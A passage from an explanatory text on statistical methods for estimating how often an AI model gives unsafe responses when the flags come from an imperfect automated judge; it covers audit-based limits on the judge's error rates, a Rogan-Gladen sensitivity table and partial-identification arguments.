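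To avoid guessing, Shen and colleagues take the limits from the audit. They use 75% credible intervals, ranges with a 75% probability of containing the value given the data and a neutral starting assumption. In the example, these allow a sensitivity of 64% to 88% and a false-alarm rate of 1.2% to 2.5%. The unconstrained fit gives 81% and 1.8%, both already within these ranges, so the limits do not change the estimate of 3.2%.

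Limits on the fit help more in smaller audits, where an unconstrained fit can be further off. In tests that included estimating how often a model gave unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version with separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by as much as 30%. These figures describe the accuracy of the estimate, not the coverage of an interval. The theory does not apply to limits taken from the same labels as the estimate. Such limits also cannot correct an unrepresentative audit, because they come from it.

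Sensitivity analysis makes the dependence on assumptions visible. (The name refers to how much the answer changes, not to the judge's sensitivity.) Suppose the evaluator has no audit, only the judge's flag rate of 4.38%, and believes that the judge catches 60% to 90% of unsafe transcripts and flags 1% to 3% of safe ones. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives these unsafe rates:

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 90% |
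|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| 3% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Adding the sampling error of the flag rate at the two extremes gives a range of 1.1% to 6.4%. If the transcripts are independent and both error rates lie within the stated limits, ranges computed this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of studies.

Manski and Molinari recommend starting with weak assumptions that most readers would accept, reporting the whole range of rates those assumptions allow, and then showing how each stronger assumption narrows it. They object to the common practice of reporting a few estimates, each under a different strong assumption, when none of the assumptions is realistic. Stoye adds that the assumptions should not fix the answer in advance. Manski and Molinari had assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative virus tests were wrong, and Stoye points out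 that no data could then have brought their upper limit on the infection rate below 40%. Similarly, if an evaluator assumes that at least 1% of passed transcripts are unsafe, the estimated unsafe rate will be at least 1% even if the judge flags nothing. Limits on the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate do not have this effect, and an evaluator can compare them with audits of the same judge elsewhere.
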